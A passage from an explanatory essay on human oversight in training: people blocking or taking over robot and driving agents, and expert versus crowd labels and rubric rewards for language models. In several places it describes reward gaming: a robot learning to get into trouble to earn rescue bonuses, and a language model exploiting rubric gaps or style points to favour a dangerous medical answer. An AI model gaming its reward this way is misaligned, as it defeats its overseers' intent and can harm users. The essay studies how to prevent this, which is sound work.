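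Mistakes in the Blocker's training labels had contributed to the deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the labels in its 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Such checks would be even more important with crowd labels.

The human time required is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation. A beginner agent tried the forbidden move about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds × 166 × 120). An agent that already avoided the move would try it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. This kind of training is therefore slower with a safer agent, because the person spends nearly all the time watching safe behavior. For Montezuma's Revenge, which has many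 ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

The overseer needed no skill at the games, because the researchers had chosen catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many accidents have to be prevented sooner. When a Pong player is about to lose a point, the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A human overseer may also be too slow for a moving machine. The Pong overseer took 0.8 seconds over each observation, and a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.2 metres in that time.

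### Taking over and correcting

A person who takes the controls can also show the agent what to do instead. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a line of methods that use these takeovers in different ways. HG-DAgger trains the agent to imitate the corrections, RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, and HIL-SERL adds the corrections to its reinforcement learning data. Because people correct the agent in states its own errors lead to, the data include recoveries that ordinary expert demonstrations lack.

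*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator with real human drivers, whose own success rate was 95%. Its method, PPL, shows the driver where the car will be over the next second if it continues its current action. If the driver takes over, PPL trains the policy to imitate the correction. PPL also assumes that the driver would prefer the same correction to the car's action in the next four predicted states, so the policy learns from one takeover about dangers the car never reached. Extending this assumption further ahead made the policy worse, because a correction that suits the current state may be wrong half a second later.

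In the table, Thrifty-DAgger hands control to the driver when a state looks unfamiliar or risky. In the other three takeover methods, the driver decides when to step in. IWR imitates the driver's corrections, and PVP learns a value function that favours the driver's actions.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning recorded driving | 20,000 | 0% |
| IWR | 5,200 of 10,000 | 23% |
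| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 of 10,000 | 45% |
| PVP | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% |
| PPL | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% |

PPL's training took only 12 minutes, but the middle column understates the work because the driver had to watch all 10,000 steps to know when to take over. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe this constant vigilance as a bottleneck that causes fatigue, slow reactions and high costs.

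PPL also assumes that people always know the best correction and carry it out accurately. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Q-OIL*, where eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The participants' corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations and often favoured a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

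More surprisingly, people's takeovers were predicted by a stretch without progress, not by a single bad action. Waiting for progress to stall is a sensible way to help a stuck robot but a poor way to prevent accidents, because a cart can make good progress on its task while heading quickly towards someone's foot. The tasks involved picking up and assembling objects, so the study doesn't show how people react to visible danger. But it does suggest that the warehouse should explicitly tell its supervisors to watch for danger as well as delay.

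Q-OIL, the method in the paper, treats corrections as hints about where to explore. It gives a bonus b to every step under human control and trains the policy on a value function with the target

r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where Q_task is a separate value function that never sees the bonus. With a single value function, the bonus would spread back to earlier steps. A bonus of 0.1 would still add 0.09 ten steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble so that someone would rescue it. On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL succeeded 10% to 50% more often than other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of those runs, and the results don't include a count of accidents.

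### Stepping in at the right time

If a driver takes over too early, the policy never reaches the risky states it needs to learn about, but if the driver waits too long, no correction can prevent the crash. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) handles this trade-off in simulated driving by calculating whether a collision-free path still exists. If one does, it triggers a takeover when a collision is imminent or when repeated checks confirm a less urgent conflict. A person at the warehouse would have to judge this by eye.

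For tasks without much danger, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the first three to five attempts, then mostly let the robot explore within safe boundaries, and give another full demonstration after five failures in a row. According to the paper, operators can't follow this routine strictly.

The handover itself can cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch between the robot's position and the operator's can make the robot move abruptly and perform worse afterwards. A newcomer who panics and grabs the joystick might also steer the cart into the frame it was about to miss.

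Software can take over some of the routine rescues. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) trains a model to notice unproductive exploration and return the robot to a promising state. On real robots, this cut human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, still relies on a person to step in when safety requires it. That person has less to do but must keep watching, which may make the job harder to do well.

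### Skill and time for each job

These methods divide the work in ways that suit different people:

| Job | Skill needed | Human time in one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Careful control close to hazards | 160 hours (Rahtz and colleagues) |
| Judging imagined clips | Recognising danger, with time to replay the clip | 10 hours (Rahtz and colleagues) |
| Blocking actions | Recognising danger before it happens | 4.5 hours per game (Saunders and colleagues) |
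| Taking over | Recognising danger in time and steering out of it | 12 minutes (Cai and colleagues) |

The times aren't directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues' car received a list of 259 measurements, while the apple-collecting agent had to learn from raw images, and its simulator could be reused for other tasks. Still, a warehouse that can supervise its cart closely for a few hours should probably consider takeovers before it pays for a simulator. Trained drivers should handle the takeovers, which demand the most skill because the person has to rescue the cart from an awkward position at short notice. Newcomers could judge clips, since answering slowly there does no harm.

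If the warehouse wants a simulator, most of the cost will be for exploration. At its pay rates, 160 hours would cost $3,200 with newcomers or $16,000 with trained drivers, compared with $200 for ten hours of newcomers' sketches. The money would be poorly spent on more sketches, since Rahtz and colleagues' agent stopped improving after roughly 250 of them, while the simulator kept improving with more recordings. As a compromise, newcomers could do most of the exploring around a foam door frame, and trained drivers could then record a few hours near the real one. Foam would give way when the cart hit it, unlike wood, so the warehouse could discard the recordings of collisions and keep those of approaches.

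## Expert and crowd labels in language model training

Exploration is much less dangerous for a language model than for a cart, because a bad answer harms nobody until someone acts on it. Generating another thousand answers costs very little, so most of the human work is judging them.

A language model is a policy in the same sense as the cart's controller. The state is the question plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. An episode is one answer. Developers start with a form of cloning, in which the model learns to predict the next token, first in a huge amount of human text and then in example answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer.

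Robots usually learn a few tasks at a time, whereas a single language model has to answer medical questions, fix code and write condolence letters. Most of these language tasks have no automatic test of success. Annotators need only a browser to label them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, compared with about 100 people in the Uni-RLHF crowd. The published dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, each judged by at least three people.

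### Errors that a reader can't see

People usually judge a language model's answer as a whole. A 400-token answer may get one vote, and that vote doesn't show which sentence led the rater to prefer or reject the answer.

The hazards are also harder to see than a cart's. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians assessed chatbots' answers. In one of their survey's examples of a dangerous omission, a parent asks how to manage a child's fever, and the chatbot doesn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38 °C needs emergency care. In another, an alcoholic asks how to quit and isn't warned that withdrawal can be physically dangerous.

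Both answers could be fluent, kind and correct in every sentence, and a parent who has never heard of the three-month rule can't notice that it is missing.

### Expert and crowd verdicts on the same answers

Several studies compare expert and crowd judgements without training a model on them. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers and experts judged answers with known faults. When the crowd judged accuracy, its votes gave short correct answers an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 963, and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. An 8-point gap means the crowd would pick the correct answer only about 51% of the time. Experts were better at spotting the errors, though not perfect, and both groups struggled to notice spelling and grammar mistakes.

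Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians' ratings of accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm differed clearly between the chatbots. The laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were, and gave all three chatbots similarly good marks. Because the groups used different scales, the study doesn't show that laypeople would have misjudged accuracy. But the lay ratings alone wouldn't have shown which chatbots were more likely to cause harm.

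MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, allows a closer comparison because two crowd workers and two experts judged every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Over the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties.

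These figures don't show who was right. The two experts judged 50.1% of pairs differently across the whole dataset, so one expert's opinion is an unreliable standard for deciding that the crowd was wrong.

The differences largely cancelled out when Jha used the labels to rank six language models. The expert and crowd labels produced the same order, although Jha estimates an 86% chance of at least one change in a ranking of ten models. A reward model benefits less from this cancelling because it learns from individual pairs. If the crowd consistently prefers a confident wrong answer, the reward model can learn that preference.

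Replacing the crowd with a language model may not bring the labels closer to an expert's. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This may be because the models had learned from crowd labels, but Jha couldn't test that.

Crowds do much better on harms that ordinary people recognise. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six screened German speakers labelled TikTok items for hate speech. An independent expert then labelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of these items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.65 against 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study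 used only one expert, so it doesn't show how a panel would have labelled the items, but it suggests that paying experts to label every clear case would waste money.

### Whose judgement should count

Laypeople can also see problems that experts miss, such as an explanation that only another doctor would understand, which is of little use to a parent even if it is correct. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, laypeople tended to find one chatbot's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

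Some questions may not have an expert answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators whose judgements serve as evidence from annotators who have the authority to decide. A pharmacist's judgement about whether a dose is dangerous is better evidence than a layperson's. But a pharmacist has no special claim to decide how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, while the people who will use the chatbot arguably do.

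Groups of users differ in what they consider unsafe, so giving users a say requires choosing which users to ask. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collects many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations. It keeps the spread of ratings for each age group, gender and racial or ethnic group instead of reducing the ratings to one label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in these ratings.

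Suppose 60% of one group of annotators and 10% of another consider a joke harmful. Overall, 20% of annotators will object if the first group makes up a fifth of the crowd, and 35% will if the groups are equal in size. A majority vote would label the joke safe in both cases. Keeping the groups' ratings separate would at least let a developer find the answers that most of one group consider unsafe and decide openly what to do about them.

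### Experts who disagree with each other

Experts don't always apply a single standard either. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute joint practice session. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. Disagreement was particularly high for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and lowest for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

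The psychiatrists' clearest disagreement was over whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Averaging those marks gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle what a chatbot ought to say.

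Physicians disagree less on narrower questions. HealthBench is a test of medical answers in which physicians wrote the marking criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a particular criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would split on about 35%.

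Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others in their ratings. In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing a few harsh or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the patient's age to a question might therefore reduce disagreement with little effort, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the total variation.

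Training can hide such disagreements. If developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote, a 6–4 split and a 10–0 result produce the same label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. A model trained on such rewards would learn to take one side firmly on questions that divide people.

### From labels to a trained model

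HelpSteer3 covers the process from collecting human labels to training a policy. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label science and mathematics answers, and experience as software engineers to label code. The requirements for general annotators were less strict. Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each group's labels and measured how often each model scored the better of two answers higher in two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

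| Source of labels | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General annotators | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| All three groups | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual annotators | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The science specialists' labels did about as well as the general annotators' with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. The two groups judged different answers, so this is not strong evidence in favour of experts. Reported agreement between annotators is very high in every group, partly because Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements and comparisons with large disagreements before measuring it.

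The reward model trained on the software engineers' labels did worst on JudgeBench's coding problems, with 54.8% correct, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on general annotators' labels and 66.7% for the one trained on science specialists' labels. Wang and colleagues think this is because the engineers were asked to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench counts only correctness.

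They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately with each of three reward models. One reward model was trained on the general, science and code labels together, one was trained on the multilingual labels, and one was an earlier reward model. The last column gives scores on Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests. Before this training, Llama scored 62.4.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard after training |
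|---|---|---|
| General, science and code labels | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual labels | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Earlier reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. Metz and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with simulated robots, so for language models too, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to how the policy behaves.

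Answer length may partly explain the first policy's high Arena Hard score. The reward model trained on general, science and code labels preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the multilingual reward model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If the Arena Hard judge also favors long answers, the score partly reflects a shared bias toward length. Wang and colleagues had also removed potentially unsafe requests from the data, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

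None of these experiments trained one policy on experts' labels and another on a crowd's labels for the same answers. There is therefore little direct evidence about how much safer a model becomes when experts compare the answers, and the case for paying them rests mainly on the errors they catch.

### Writing expert judgement down

Experts don't have to judge every answer themselves. They can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, and a language model can check thousands of answers against it. The points then become the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

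r = Σ_j w_j · c_j / Σ_j w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

Here is a made-up rubric for a parent who writes that their ten-week-old daughter has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks how to bring it down. It uses those weights multiplied by ten. Four possible answers are:

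- A: Keep her cool, offer extra feeds and check again in the morning.
- B: Fever can be serious in babies, so ring your doctor today.
- C: Several paragraphs about feeds and clothing, ending with advice to take her to emergency care now.
- D: Take her to emergency care now, followed by what to bring.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get emergency care now | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
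| Avoids advice to wait and see | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Puts the emergency advice first | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Uses words that any parent would understand | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 3 | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| Reward | | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A single safe-or-unsafe label would give A and B a 0, and C and D a 1. The rubric gives all four different scores. It also shows why C lost points, so a developer can see that the model's answer includes the rule but makes it hard to find.

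The extra detail matters because of how many language models train. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's training signal is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. A model that answers safely 10% of the time will produce no safe answers in 43% of groups of eight. With the rubric, the model can still learn from a group of only A's and B's to prefer B, which at least sends the parent to a doctor.

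*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a model that rewrites questions for a search engine. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric of four criteria and checked its scores against human grades they had held back. They then trained the model with a reward that combined the rubric with an automatic score for the search results. The table shows how often rewards differed within a group of eight answers, and how often the trained model's search found the answer in its top three results.

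| Reward | Groups with a training signal | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Detailed automatic score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Detailed automatic score and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The detailed automatic score supplied nearly all the extra training signal, but by itself it did no better than leaving the question alone. Adding the experts' criteria took a modest amount of their time and gave a modest gain of 2 points. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether criteria from laypeople would have worked as well.

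### Rubrics compared with other uses of expert time

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways to train a small language model on medical conversations from HealthBench. They scored the resulting models on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, using physicians' rubrics.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Cloning expert answers | 20.4% |
| One overall mark from a grading model | 23.9% |
| One overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
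| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Cloning expert answers did worst. A rubric marks which parts of an answer matter, while a demonstration only shows one good answer. The models trained with rubrics also learned from their own answers, which cloning doesn't allow, so the gap isn't due to the rubrics alone.

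The human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, and both did better than rubrics written without reference answers. An hour of an expert's time might therefore be as useful for writing a good answer as for writing criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, did poorly in the main experiments because it missed what each question required.

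The test somewhat favours rubrics because it grades answers the same way the training did. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in both. But rubric training also beat training on single overall scores by a relative 7% on a multiple-choice science test, so the models hadn't merely learned to score well with a grader using a checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes similar evidence from models of very different sizes, in which training on expert-written criteria for complex instructions carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

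People can apply an expert's criteria too. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters using these criteria reached substantial agreement, and the researchers plan to use domain experts as raters in future. The contrast with Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists suggests specific criteria may help raters agree, although the two studies used different questions and scales.

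### What a rubric misses

Answer D could also recommend a dangerous dose of medicine and still score 29 out of 29, because none of the criteria mentions doses. A model can learn to exploit such a gap during training, as it can any other loophole in a reward.

Adding up points also lets style make up for a missing warning. Suppose the fever rubric had five more optional style criteria, such as a friendly tone and clear formatting, worth 3 points each. A polished version of B that met all five would score 27 out of 44. A blunt answer that opened with the emergency advice but failed all five would score 26. The model would then learn to prefer the more dangerous answer. It would be safer to take the emergency criterion out of the sum and treat missing it as a separate penalty with its own limit, as Safe RLHF does with harm.

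The grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared language models' verdicts with clinicians' on whether medical answers left out something important. When both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. A reward based on such verdicts could teach a model to add advice about drinking fluids but still omit an emergency warning. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, but this comparison covers only criteria already written down.

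Rubrics also don't settle every dispute between experts. With a criterion such as "reminds the user that it is an AI", the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether an answer met it, since anyone can check for a reminder. They would still have disagreed about how many points the reminder deserved.

Some of the expert budget should therefore pay experts to read finished answers without the rubric. The highest-scoring answers are a good place to start, because training will make answers like them more common. A physician who finds the dangerous dose in answer D can add a criterion for it, and the grading model can then check every later answer for the same mistake. Ordinary users could also read a sample and report the warnings they didn't understand.
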